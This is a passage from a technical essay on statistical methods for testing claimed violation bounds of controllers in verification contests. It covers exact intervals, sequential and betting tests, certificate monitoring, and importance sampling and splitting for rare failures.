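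The Wilson interval is a better approximation and never shrinks to a point, but it can lead judges to reject correct claims too often. Suppose an entrant claims b = 0.00017 for a controller with exactly that violation probability. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 episodes is 16%. A single violation puts the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval at about 0.000177, just above the claim. The judges would therefore reject a correct bound 16% of the time, although they would believe the rate was 2.5%.

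Software often uses such methods by default. Budde and colleagues surveyed eleven statistical model checkers and found eight that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs. Five of those eight used a sound method:

| Default method, fixed number of runs | Tools | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC | yes |
| Okamoto | C-SMC, Plasma Lab, an earlier version of MODES | yes, but wasteful |
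| Wilson, without continuity correction | FIG | no |
| Student's t | PRISM | no |
| Normal approximation | SBIP | no |

When the user set the precision and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten tools were sound, and both used Okamoto's bound.

Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, MODES, to follow their recommendations. They write in the text that it now uses Clopper-Pearson, but their table lists a corrected Wilson interval, which they class as unsound for probabilities near 0 or 1. MODES lets users name the method on the command line, and a contest organiser should do so. Organisers can also easily bypass the tools' statistics by exporting n and k and computing the limits separately.

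### Confirming a bound

A bound that survives a refutation test may still be wrong. Budde and colleagues describe how to turn any sound interval into a test with three possible answers. The answer is yes if the whole interval lies below the threshold, no if it lies above, and unknown if the threshold falls inside. For a claimed bound, these correspond to confirmed, refuted and undecided.

To confirm b, the organiser has to show that the results would be improbable if p were greater than b. The cheapest way is a run with no violations. A controller with p = b gets through n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − b)^n, and this is at most α if

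n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − b).

At α = 0.05, confirming a violation bound b takes about 3/b episodes with no violations, or 299 for b = 0.01, 2,995 for b = 0.001 and 29,956 for b = 0.0001. One ARCH-COMP team simulated six runs. A controller that fails one time in ten has a 53% chance of showing no violation in that many runs. Confirming a success probability of 0.9 takes 29 runs with no violations.

The test is hard on entrants whose bounds are correct. Suppose the claim is b = 0.001 and the true violation probability is half that. The chance of no violation in 2,995 episodes is

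(1 − 0.0005)^2,995 ≈ 0.22,

so the entrant fails 78% of the time. Even a controller ten times safer than claimed fails about 26% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, p has to be about 58 times smaller than b.

The organiser can allow some violations if the test runs more episodes. Confirming b = 0.001 takes about 4,740 episodes with one violation allowed and about 6,290 with two. The organiser would need about 25,500 episodes and a limit of 17 violations to give the entrant with p = 0.0005 a 90% chance of passing.

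### The power to catch a bound that is too low

The power of a refutation test is its chance of rejecting a bound that is too low by a stated factor. If the claimed bound b is 0.001 and the true violation probability p is 0.002, twice the claim, a test of 1,000 episodes has only a 14% chance of producing the four or more violations needed to reject the bound.

The table gives the smallest number of episodes that reaches 80% or 90% power at α = 0.05, calculated from the binomial distribution. Figures above 10,000 are rounded to the nearest hundred. The last column gives the number of violations that refutes the bound at that n.

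| True p as a multiple of b | Power | b = 0.01 | b = 0.001 | b = 0.0001 | Violations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 905 | 9,061 | 90,600 | 15 |
| 2 | 90% | 1,235 | 12,400 | 123,800 | 19 |
| 5 | 80% | 110 | 1,102 | 11,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 132 | 1,335 | 13,400 | 4 |
| 10 | 80% | 29 | 299 | 2,994 | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 52 | 531 | 5,321 | 3 |

Along each row, dividing b by ten multiplies the number of episodes needed by almost exactly ten. When violations are rare, their number depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so a test of a smaller bound needs proportionally more episodes to produce the same count. The number of violations needed to refute the bound stays the same.

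The size of the error matters even more. If f is the true p divided by b, a controller at its bound would produce nb violations on average, with a standard deviation of about √(nb). The real controller averages fnb, with a standard deviation of about √(fnb). For 90% power at α = 0.05, the gap between the averages has to cover 1.645 of the first standard deviation and 1.282 of the second, which gives

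n ≈ (1/b) × ((1.645 + 1.282√f)/(f − 1))².

For f = 2 this comes to about 12/b, close to the exact figure. For f = 1.5 it is 41/b, and for f = 1.1 it is about 890/b. At b = 0.001, detecting a true violation rate 10% above the claimed bound (0.0011 instead of 0.001) takes nearly 900,000 episodes, so no practical contest will reliably detect errors that small.

More episodes do not always give more power. At b = 0.001, a test of 1,360 episodes needs four violations to refute the bound, and has about a 29% chance of doing so if the true p is 0.002. With 1,370 episodes, the test needs five violations and its power drops to 14%, no better than with 1,000. An organiser should therefore choose n just below a point where the threshold rises. For the same reason, tests slightly larger than the 12,400 episodes in the table can dip just below 90% power, and the power stays above 90% only from about 14,100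 episodes.

An organiser can catch a large error with few episodes by testing from the right starting place. For the robot that fails half the time from starting place B, ten episodes from B would be enough to test the claim of 0.01. Two violations would refute it, and at least two would occur 98.9% of the time. Covering every starting region takes far more episodes. The anaesthesia problem had 4,800 cells, and confirming b = 0.01 at 299 episodes per cell would take more than 1.4 million episodes, before any correction for running so many tests.

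### The same limit in aviation and driving

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft computers and similar systems, which traditionally had to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, a system fails once every ten billion hours on average. One test unit would need about 1.1 million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 units running side by side would need 114 years.

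Their statistical test is the refutation test measured in hours instead of episodes. It rejects the hypothesis that the system is as reliable as required if failures come too quickly. For α = 0.05, three failures within 8.18 billion hours of total running time refute a claimed average of ten billion hours between failures. If the system is ten times worse than claimed, the test detects this about 99% of the time. A test that required only one failure would need a much shorter period to keep α at 0.05, and would detect it only about 40% of the time.

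Butler and Finelli also worked out what happens if testing runs faster than real time. If a program processes ten inputs a second and each test input takes a tenth of a second, waiting for a failure at the 10⁻⁹ level takes 1.1 million years on average. If the program receives one input a day and can be tested at the same speed, the wait is 1.3 years. They expected faster testing to help little in practice, because flight-control software is fast and slow systems usually need longer to process each input. Large tests are more practical for a contest in simulation. At one second of computing per episode, the 12,400 episodes for b = 0.001 take about three and a half hours on one processor. Confirming b = 10⁻⁹ with no violations would still take a thousand processors about 35 days, and few simulators are accurate enough for a result at that level to mean much.

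Tests of self-driving cars have usually aimed to confirm that the cars are safe. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

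That figure assumes no deaths. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, demonstrating it with 80% power would take more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. If it were 5% lower, it would take 215 billion miles. Showing a 20% improvement in reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths, would take 65 million miles, or about three years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

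The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) has since reported more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But the record includes a death. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car. If the terms of the claim count this as a failure, and no other death occurs, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. When the total was 220.6 million miles, Waymo stated on its safety page that it had not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone.

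The same page reported 94% fewer crashes with at least one serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance, or 47 fewer. This implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicted 50. Large differences take less data to establish, so the same mileage is easily enough here, and the table's rows for a factor of ten need few episodes.

### Which burden suits a contest

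Butler and Finelli call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. In a refutation test, α limits the producer's risk, so an entrant passes unless there is strong evidence against its claimed bound. In a confirmation test, α limits the consumer's risk, and the entrant needs strong evidence that the bound holds. A regulator deciding whether to allow a controller onto the road has good reason to want a confirmation test.

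A contest should normally use refutation, because entrants already supply a certificate as their argument for b, and the episodes are there to expose mistakes in it. Confirmation would also penalise tight bounds, which a contest is meant to encourage. An entrant whose bound is perfectly tight, with b equal to p, would pass the zero-violation test at most 5% of the time. Entrants would therefore do better to claim bounds dozens of times higher than necessary.

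Refutation has the opposite weakness, because a small test usually fails to catch a bound that is too low by a factor of two. If lower bounds earn more points, entrants gain by shading their claims downwards. The organiser has to address this partly through the scoring rule, and partly by running enough episodes and refusing claims that are too small for the test to check. If the organiser can run 100,000 episodes per entrant and wants a 90% chance of catching bounds that are too low by a factor of two, the smallest acceptable b is about 0.000124. If catching errors of a factor of ten is enough, it is about 0.0000053. Without such a floor, an entrant whose controller has p = 0.000001 could claim a bound of 0.0000001, which is ten times too low, and still have about a 90% chance of no violations in 100,000 episodes. Entrants who can prove a bound below the floor can still enter by claiming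 the floor.

The organiser also has to choose α. At α = 0.05, a contest with twenty correct bounds could wrongly refute one of them on average. At α = 0.001, refuting b = 0.001 in 1,000 episodes takes six violations instead of four, and a test with 90% power against an error of a factor of two needs roughly twice as many episodes. The stricter α is probably worth the extra episodes when the verdict is a public one that an entrant's certificate is wrong. The judges can publish n, k and both Clopper-Pearson limits with the verdict, so that a regulator who wants the bound confirmed can see how far the same episodes go towards confirming it.

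## Stopping a test early without spoiling it

Running all 12,400 episodes of a test is wasteful if the controller has already broken the rule ten times in the first 500. Stopping such tests early can save about half the episodes on average, but thresholds designed for a fixed number of episodes are valid only if judges check the results once.

### What repeated checking does to the error rate

Suppose an entrant claims b = 0.001 and the true violation probability p is also 0.001, so the bound is correct. The judges apply the exact refutation test at α = 0.05 after every episode and stop as soon as it rejects the bound. The test rejects the bound if it sees one violation within the first 51 episodes, two within the first 355 or three within the first 818. Each of these thresholds alone would wrongly reject the bound at most 5% of the time, but the judges now reject it if any threshold is met.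 The chance of a false refutation within 1,000 episodes is about 11%, compared with 1.9% for a single check at the end. Within 10,000 episodes it is about 22%.

The error keeps growing as long as the test runs. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that for a fair coin, the standard intervals, including Clopper-Pearson at a strict enough confidence level, will eventually exclude the true probability. They found the same mistake in the correctness proofs of several published algorithms that sample until an interval is narrow enough. They could not make the programs themselves fail reliably, probably because most use the Okamoto bound, which is wide enough to hide the error.

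Stopping a test once its confidence interval is narrow enough can make the interval less reliable than claimed, even if the judges aren't waiting for a particular verdict, because the width depends on the results. With 90% confidence and a target half-width of 0.05, a Clopper-Pearson interval is narrow enough after 29 episodes if none of them is a violation, but takes up to 290 if about half are. A run that happens to have few violations at first therefore stops early, before later violations can correct the estimate. Budde and colleagues calculated that, at these settings, this "sequential Clopper-Pearson" method captures the true violation probability p less than 90% of the time for some values of p.

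They found the same for the Chow-Robbins method, which recomputes the Wald interval after every episode. Applied literally, it would stop after one safe episode, when the Wald interval has zero width. Budde and colleagues also tried it on 44 benchmark problems where the goal is to estimate an average cost or reward instead of a probability. On the worst of them, the "95%" intervals contained the true value 72% of the time. If the user sets a precision instead of a number of runs, COSMOS switches to Chow-Robbins, and UPPAAL SMC switches to sequential Clopper-Pearson.

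The simplest repair is to decide in advance when to look and divide α among the looks. With ten looks, one every 1,000 episodes, each look can use 0.005. Refuting b = 0.001 then takes five violations at the first look instead of four, and 20 at the last instead of 16. If the test has no planned end, the shares of α have to shrink so that their sum never exceeds α. Kueffner and colleagues show that the shares should not shrink too fast. If the looks are evenly spaced and each gets half the α of the one before, the intervals never narrow to a point, however long the test runs.

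### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that allows a check after every episode. It compares two exact values of p, the probability of a violation per episode. For a claimed bound of 0.001, these could be p₀ = 0.001, the claim itself, and p₁ = 0.002, a higher rate that the organiser wants to catch. The organiser also chooses two error rates, here α = 0.05 for rejecting the bound when p = 0.001 and β = 0.10 for accepting it when p = 0.002.

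The judges keep a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under p₁ divided by their probability under p₀. It starts at 1. A violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.001 = 2, and a safe episode multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, or about 0.999. The test stops when the ratio reaches either of two thresholds:

- at (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18 or more, the judges reject the bound
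- at β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105 or less, they accept it.

The judges reject the bound if they count five violations within the first 579 episodes or six within 1,272, and each further violation extends the limit by about 693 episodes. If there are no violations, the test ends in the entrant's favour after 2,248 episodes.

Values of p between 0.001 and 0.002 form the indifference region, where the organiser accepts either answer. Budde and colleagues count the test as sound on that condition. A controller with p = 0.0015 breaks its claimed bound, but the test isn't guaranteed to catch it. Acceptance is evidence, with a 10% error rate, that p is below 0.002, but it doesn't show that p is below 0.001.

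Wald's approximation for the average length of the test divides the average logarithm of the ratio at the end by its average change per episode. If p = 0.002, the ratio ends near 18 in 90% of tests and near 0.105 in the rest, so

(0.9 × ln 18 + 0.1 × ln 0.105)/(0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999)) = 2.376/0.000387 ≈ 6,140 episodes.

If p = 0.001, the same calculation gives −1.994/−0.000307 ≈ 6,490. Both estimates are slightly too low, because a violation doubles the ratio and usually pushes it well past 18. Correcting for this gives averages of about 6,700 and 6,600 episodes, and an actual false-refutation rate of about 4%. A fixed test with similar error rates takes 12,400 episodes.

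The saving is larger when the claim is far from the truth. By the same approximation, a controller ten times safer than claimed passes after about 2,400 episodes, and one with p = 0.01, ten times worse than claimed, fails after about 530. Tests are longest inside the indifference region, where the average reaches nearly 10,000 episodes, and a single test can run much longer. The organiser can cap the test length and let a bound stand if the ratio has not reached 18 by then. This cannot raise the false-refutation rate, but it lets a few more bad bounds through.

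### Betting against the claim

The likelihood ratio can also be read as a gambler's wealth. A sceptic starts with one unit and, before each episode, stakes a fraction s of it on a violation. The claim sets the odds. If b = 0.01, a violation is supposed to happen at most once in 100 episodes, so a winning bet returns 100 times the stake. The wealth is therefore multiplied by

- 1 − s + s/b after a violation
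- 1 − s after a safe episode.

On average the multiplier is 1 − s + sp/b, which is at most 1 if the bound is correct. Like the gambler in the barrier-certificate argument, the sceptic then cannot expect to gain and cannot go into debt, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. At α = 0.05, the judges can reject the bound as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The inequality holds however long the test runs, so the judges can check constantly, stop when they like, or add more episodes to a test that looks promising.

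The stake affects how quickly the sceptic wins. If the sceptic suspects that the true rate is q, the stake that makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest is

s = (q − b)/(1 − b).

This is the Kelly stake, named after the physicist John Kelly. For b = 0.01 and a suspected rate of 0.05, it is about 4% of current wealth. A violation then multiplies the wealth by 5, and a safe episode by 0.96. In the following run, violations occur in episodes 12, 30 and 41:

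| Episodes | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | safe | 0.64 |
| 12 | violation | 3.18 |
| 13–29 | safe | 1.58 |
| 30 | violation | 7.88 |
| 31–40 | safe | 5.22 |
| 41 | violation | 26.1 |

The wealth passes 20 at episode 41, and the judges reject the bound. A sceptic who instead staked half the wealth each time would have had less than 0.0005 units left before the first violation and would never have recovered in this run.

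With the Kelly stake, the multipliers equal those of Wald's likelihood ratio, so a violation doubles the wealth when b = 0.001 and q = 0.002. *Safe Testing* (2019) draws the same connection and notes that much of the existing work on sequential tests can be reused for betting. Unlike Wald's test, a betting test needs no second hypothesis to be valid, so the false-refutation rate stays below α even if the sceptic's suspicion is completely wrong.

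A wrong suspicion does reduce the test's power. A sceptic who always bets as if p were 0.002 loses money in the long run whenever p is below about 0.00144, even if p exceeds the bound of 0.001. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this by replacing the fixed suspicion with the average rate observed so far. Another remedy is to split the starting unit among several sceptics, who might suspect that p is two, five and ten times b, and add up their wealth. If p is twice b, a three-way split delays the refutation by at most about 2,800 episodes on average.

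When tests are expensive, a simulator can supply the suspected violation rate. Chen and Weng (2026) propose this for robots in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*. Several simulators predict each physical run, and those that have predicted well get more weight. They prove that the guarantee holds even if every simulator is useless, as long as the stake is set before the run, so bad simulators only slow the test. Their stake formula is an approximation that stakes too little when violations are rare. For b = 0.001 and p = 0.002, it stakes half the Kelly amount even with perfect simulators, and the logarithm of the wealth grows about a fifth more slowly. An organiser who counts violations should use the exact formula.

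Statisticians call the sceptic's wealth at the end of a test an e-value. It is the observed value of an e-variable, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines as a non-negative random quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The wealth followed over time is an e-process. A confidence sequence comes from running a separate sceptic against every possible value of p and, after each episode, keeping the values that have not yet been refuted. These values form an interval, and with 95% probability all the intervals in the sequence contain p. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the past decade of statistical inference, calls this theory the most technically novel development of that period.

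A test that can stop at any time catches fewer false bounds than a fixed test of the same maximum length. If p = 0.002, a sceptic with the ideal stake needs about 8,400 episodes on average to refute b = 0.001. If the organiser stops all tests at 12,400 episodes, the sceptic catches about 80% of such bounds, while the fixed test catches 90%. The organiser still needs a cap because the sceptic has no natural point to give up when the bound is correct.

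Betting can also confirm a bound. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) bets against the hypothesis that a risk is above its limit, so large wealth is evidence of safety. In a contest, the gambler would bet on safe episodes at the odds that p = b implies. For b = 0.001, a gambler who stakes everything each time reaches a wealth of 20 after 2,995 safe episodes, exactly the length of the zero-violation test, but loses everything if there is a single violation. With smaller stakes, the gambler can survive a few violations, but the test takes longer.

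### Monitoring the certificate instead of counting violations

A violation count uses only one yes-or-no result per episode. If the entrant has submitted a barrier certificate, the judges can bet at every step that its function B will rise by more than the permitted amount, c. If B rises by more than c on average, the certificate does not hold in the test environment.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does this for a broad family of certificates, including barrier certificates. After each step, the monitor computes a score by taking the change in the certificate's value, subtracting the allowed change, and dividing by a limit on how far the result could fall below zero. The score is therefore never below −1, and its average is at most zero while the condition holds. The monitor multiplies its wealth by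 1 + stake × score and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false one below 5%.

The simplest example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and moves in steps of 0.01. It slips backwards a quarter of the time, so it advances 0.005 per step on average, and the certificate requires that rate. The robot slips more often on a hill that the model leaves out, and in the mildest version its average progress on the steepest part falls to 0.00375 per step. It still heads towards the target, so a test that counted failures to arrive might find nothing wrong. But the certificate is false on the hill, and a monitor can detect this within a single run.

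The monitor uses the stake that would have earned the most on past scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of weighting those scores: all equally, recent ones more heavily, or those from nearby states more heavily. They tested all three on a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a standard linear controller, each with disturbances that the certificate did not allow for. The table shows how many runs out of 50 had an alarm and, where at least half did, the median number of steps before it.

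| Disturbance | Steps where the certificate fails | Equal weights | Recent steps | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, random inflow in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, random inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
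| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the certificate fails in some regions but holds on average over the run, so a monitor that pools all its scores misses the failure. A monitor that gives more weight to nearby states detects it in the building. Across all 18 disturbed settings of the three systems, the weighted monitor raised an alarm in 84% of runs, and the other two monitors did so in 30% or less. Small errors, such as a controller that is 5% weaker, remain hard to detect even when they are present at every step.

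Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 neural-network controllers with learned certificates. Weighting nearby states again produced the most alarms, 43%, compared with about 11% when the certificate was only required not to increase on average. These results are harder to interpret because nobody had verified that the certificates held even without the added disturbances. An alarm may have been caused by the disturbance or by a certificate that was already false.

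Judges should treat an alarm as evidence that the entrant's proof does not apply to the test environment, and use the count of violations to decide whether the bound b is too low. A barrier certificate is sufficient for the bound but not necessary, so b can be correct even if the certificate fails. For the integrator chain, PRoTECT's constants gave b = 0.198. If B drifted upwards twice as fast as the certificate allows, the same formula would still guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.254, and the true probability could be far below either figure.

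The monitor also needs many steps. Each thermostat episode has 288 readings, so an alarm after 3,043 steps would take about eleven episodes. The judges can carry the wealth over from one episode to the next, as long as they don't score the jump to the new starting state.

### Choosing a method

For a ranked contest in simulation, a fixed number of episodes is usually best, because every entrant gets the same test and the observed violation rates are comparable. Early stopping distorts those rates. A refutation always comes straight after a violation, so the rate at that moment tends to be too high, as with the 7.3% (three violations in 41 episodes) at the end of the betting run above. An organiser who wants to score entrants on k/n should finish the planned episodes even after a refutation.

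Wald's test suits a qualifying round, where the organiser only has to decide whether a bound passes. It saves the most time when episodes are slow and the organiser can specify what size of error matters.

Betting is better if nobody can name that size in advance or if the length of the test is uncertain, as in hardware trials, where a robot may break or the budget may run out. It also suits a public leaderboard that updates during the contest, since anyone can watch the wealth without affecting the error rate.

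Runtime monitoring is worth adding whenever entrants submit certificates and the judges can see the full state of the system. It requires no extra episodes and can show where in the state space a model is wrong.

A betting test is valid only if the sceptic cannot cheat, so the organiser should publish the rule for choosing stakes before the first episode and give each claim a single starting unit. A sceptic who goes nearly broke and starts again with a new unit gets a second 5% chance of refuting a correct bound.

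## Testing claims about very rare failures

The number of plain episodes needed to test a claimed bound b grows in proportion to 1/b. At b = 10⁻⁶, a test with 90% power to detect that the true violation rate is twice the bound takes about 12.4 million episodes, or 143 days on one processor at one second per episode. At b = 10⁻⁹, the same test takes about 390 years.

Testing a claimed failure probability by plain simulation takes more runs as the probability gets smaller. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) needed at least 145,087 runs to establish, with 99.9999% confidence, that a learned controller breaks its constraints with probability at most 10⁻⁴. The same procedure would take about 14.5 million runs for 10⁻⁶.

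For rarer violations, an organiser can make the simulator produce dangerous disturbances more often (importance sampling) or concentrate computation on the runs that come closest to failure (importance splitting). Either method can reduce the computation needed by a factor of thousands, but it can also give a precise-looking answer that is badly wrong.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the organiser draws disturbances from a proposal distribution, under which dangerous ones are common, and corrects for this afterwards. Each episode gets a weight, w, which is the probability of its disturbances in the test environment divided by their probability under the proposal. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show that everything else about the episode cancels,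 so the weight is a product over its T steps:

w = d(x₁)/g(x₁) × d(x₂)/g(x₂) × … × d(x_T)/g(x_T).

Here x₁ is the disturbance at the first step, d is its probability in the test environment given the system's state at that step, and g is its probability under the proposal. To estimate p, the organiser adds up the weights of the violating episodes and divides by the total number of episodes.

Suppose a drone crashes only if a gust hits it in each of the last three steps before landing, and each step has a gust with probability 0.01. Then p = 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. The organiser raises the gust probability to 0.5, so that one episode in eight ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. If 1,000 episodes produce 125 crashes, the estimate is

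125 × 0.000008/1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The standard error is about 8% of p. Plain simulation would need about 143 million episodes for the same precision.

Long episodes are harder because small mismatches multiply. Over the thermostat's 288 steps, if each factor in the product varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight has a standard deviation of about 4. If each factor's standard deviation is 0.2, the weight's is about 280, and a few episodes will dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues therefore train a neural network to choose the proposal at every step from the current state. On a pendulum that a controller must keep upright, the network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. This produced failures on both sides, while 200 ordinary runs were all safe.

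*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a proposal aimed at one kind of failure can miss another without any sign of trouble in the results. Suppose a drone crashes if a single gust exceeds 5 standard deviations from the left or 4.5 from the right. The probability of a crash is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ from the left and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ from the right, so p is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The organiser knows only about crashes from the left, and so centres the proposal on a gust of 5 standard deviations from that side. After 10,000 episodes the estimate will be close to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with an apparent standard error of 2.4%. An entrant's claimed bound of b = 10⁻⁶ would seem to hold comfortably, although p is 3.7 times as large.

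The estimate is still technically unbiased, because a crash from the right would enter it with a weight of more than 10¹⁵. But the proposal produces such a crash only about once in 10²¹ episodes, so in practice the estimate misses these failures and is too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) also warns of this underestimation. Arief and colleagues recommend a mixture of proposals with one component for each region of failure. To find the regions, they train a classifier that errs only by calling safe cases dangerous, but this guarantee depends on the failures having a particular geometric shape.

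### Refuting and confirming with weighted episodes

Missing a kind of failure makes the estimate too low, which favours the entrant, so importance sampling is safer for refuting bounds than for confirming them. The judges can also use the weights in a betting test, where a violation with weight w multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1 − s + sw/b instead of 1 − s + s/b. If safe episodes count as zero, the weights average at most the true violation probability p under any proposal distribution. A poor proposal can therefore delay a refutation but cannot raise the false-refutation rate.

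Suppose an entrant claims b = 10⁻⁷ for the drone that crashes after three gusts, and each crash has w/b = 80. With a stake of 11.4%, a crash multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 10 and a safe episode multiplies it by 0.886. Two crashes in the first 15 episodes raise the wealth above 20, which refutes the bound. Plain simulation would need about three million episodes for an 80% chance of refuting it.

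Confirming a bound requires an upper limit on p that allows for large weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, cap the weights by drawing a share r of the episodes from the targeted distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − r). If Z is the estimate of p and V is the sample variance of the weighted results (zero for a safe episode, w for a violation), then with confidence 1 − δ

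p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

(In the statement of their theorem, the square root also covers the last term. The proof has the correct version.)

The last term sets a minimum for the upper limit, even with a perfect proposal. With a million episodes, 95% confidence and r = 0.15, that minimum is about 10⁻⁵. A million plain episodes without a violation give a tighter upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The weighted method is more useful when violations are uncommon but not extremely rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor with a violation probability of about 0.0137. With a million episodes, they obtained an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling.

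### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the disturbances alone. The organiser defines a series of thresholds on the way to failure, such as ever smaller gaps between a car and an obstacle, and starts many runs. Runs that reach the first threshold before the episode ends survive, and the organiser copies them until there are as many runs as before. The copies continue from where the originals crossed the threshold, but with fresh disturbances. The same thing happens at every threshold, and the estimate is the product of the surviving fractions:

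p ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m.

Suppose the thresholds are gaps of 4, 2 and 1 metres and then contact, with 1,000 runs at each stage. If 50, 40, 20 and 25 runs get through, the estimate is

0.05 × 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.025 = 10⁻⁶.

If it makes no difference where a run crosses each threshold, the standard error is about 36% of p. Plain simulation would need 7.6 million episodes to reach the same precision, compared with 4,000 partial episodes here. If one run in ten passes each threshold, estimating the probability of a failure a thousand times rarer requires only three more thresholds.

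The measure of closeness to failure is called the importance function, and it largely determines how well the method works. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, give the example of a system that fails only if its backup power supply goes down before the mains does. Counting broken components is a poor measure of danger here, because the risk also depends on when the next failure and the next repair are due. Dengler and colleagues take these times into account and abandon runs that can no longer fail within the time limit. They warn that with too few thresholds, most runs die out before they reach the target, while too many waste computing time. For failures with no obvious measure of distance, such as a language model breaking its safety policy, *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning one from data.

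Splitting can miss kinds of failure too. If most runs that cross the first thresholds are drifting slowly towards an obstacle, their copies soon make up the whole population. A run with a frozen sensor may look safe until just before it crashes, so it will probably be dropped in the early rounds. Arief and colleagues note that splitting relies on the copies spreading out enough to cover every kind of failure, and that unless this is guaranteed, the estimated failure rate can be too low without anyone noticing.

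### The lane-change benchmark

The ARCH-COMP 2025 report by Abate and colleagues includes one comparison of splitting with plain Monte Carlo simulation. The figures come from *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024). Two self-driving cars, in the left and right lanes of a three-lane road, move into the same gap in the middle lane. One of them can detect the other once the "awareness" ellipses around the two cars overlap. After a short delay, it calculates the time to collision and returns to its own lane if that time is 10 seconds or less.

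The five settings differ only in the size of the awareness ellipse, given as a multiple of the ellipse that represents the car. The last column shows how many collisions a million plain runs would produce on average if the splitting estimate were right.

| Relative size of awareness ellipse | Splitting estimate | Plain Monte Carlo | Collisions expected in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 191 |
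| 1.6275 | 8.64 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 86 |
| 1.6725 | 7.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 7.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.9 |
| 1.7375 | 5.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0.5 |

For each setting, Zaker and colleagues averaged 100 trials of 100 runs with six thresholds, which is at most 60,000 partial runs. They do not give the number of plain Monte Carlo runs, but it was probably a million, because that is the smallest number for which both positive rates correspond to whole numbers of collisions (180 and 79).

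Abate and colleagues take the three zeros as evidence that splitting is superior. In the rarest setting, a million runs would produce no collisions more often than not if the estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ is right, so the zero neither supports nor contradicts it. The zero in the third setting is harder to explain, because a million runs would produce no collisions only about once in 2,000 attempts if the splitting estimate is right. Either the researchers used fewer plain runs there or the estimate is too high. They report no standard errors, which might have helped settle this. Even with ideally placed thresholds, the error in the rarest setting would be about 9%.

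The benchmark is also very sensitive to its parameters. Enlarging the awareness ellipse by 10% makes a collision about 350 times less likely. Both papers give 0.6 seconds as the mean reaction delay, but the printed formula uses this number as the scale of a Rayleigh distribution, which gives a mean of 0.75 seconds. An entrant who used 0.6 seconds as the mean would certify a different system from the one the formula defines.

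### Estimators on problems with known answers

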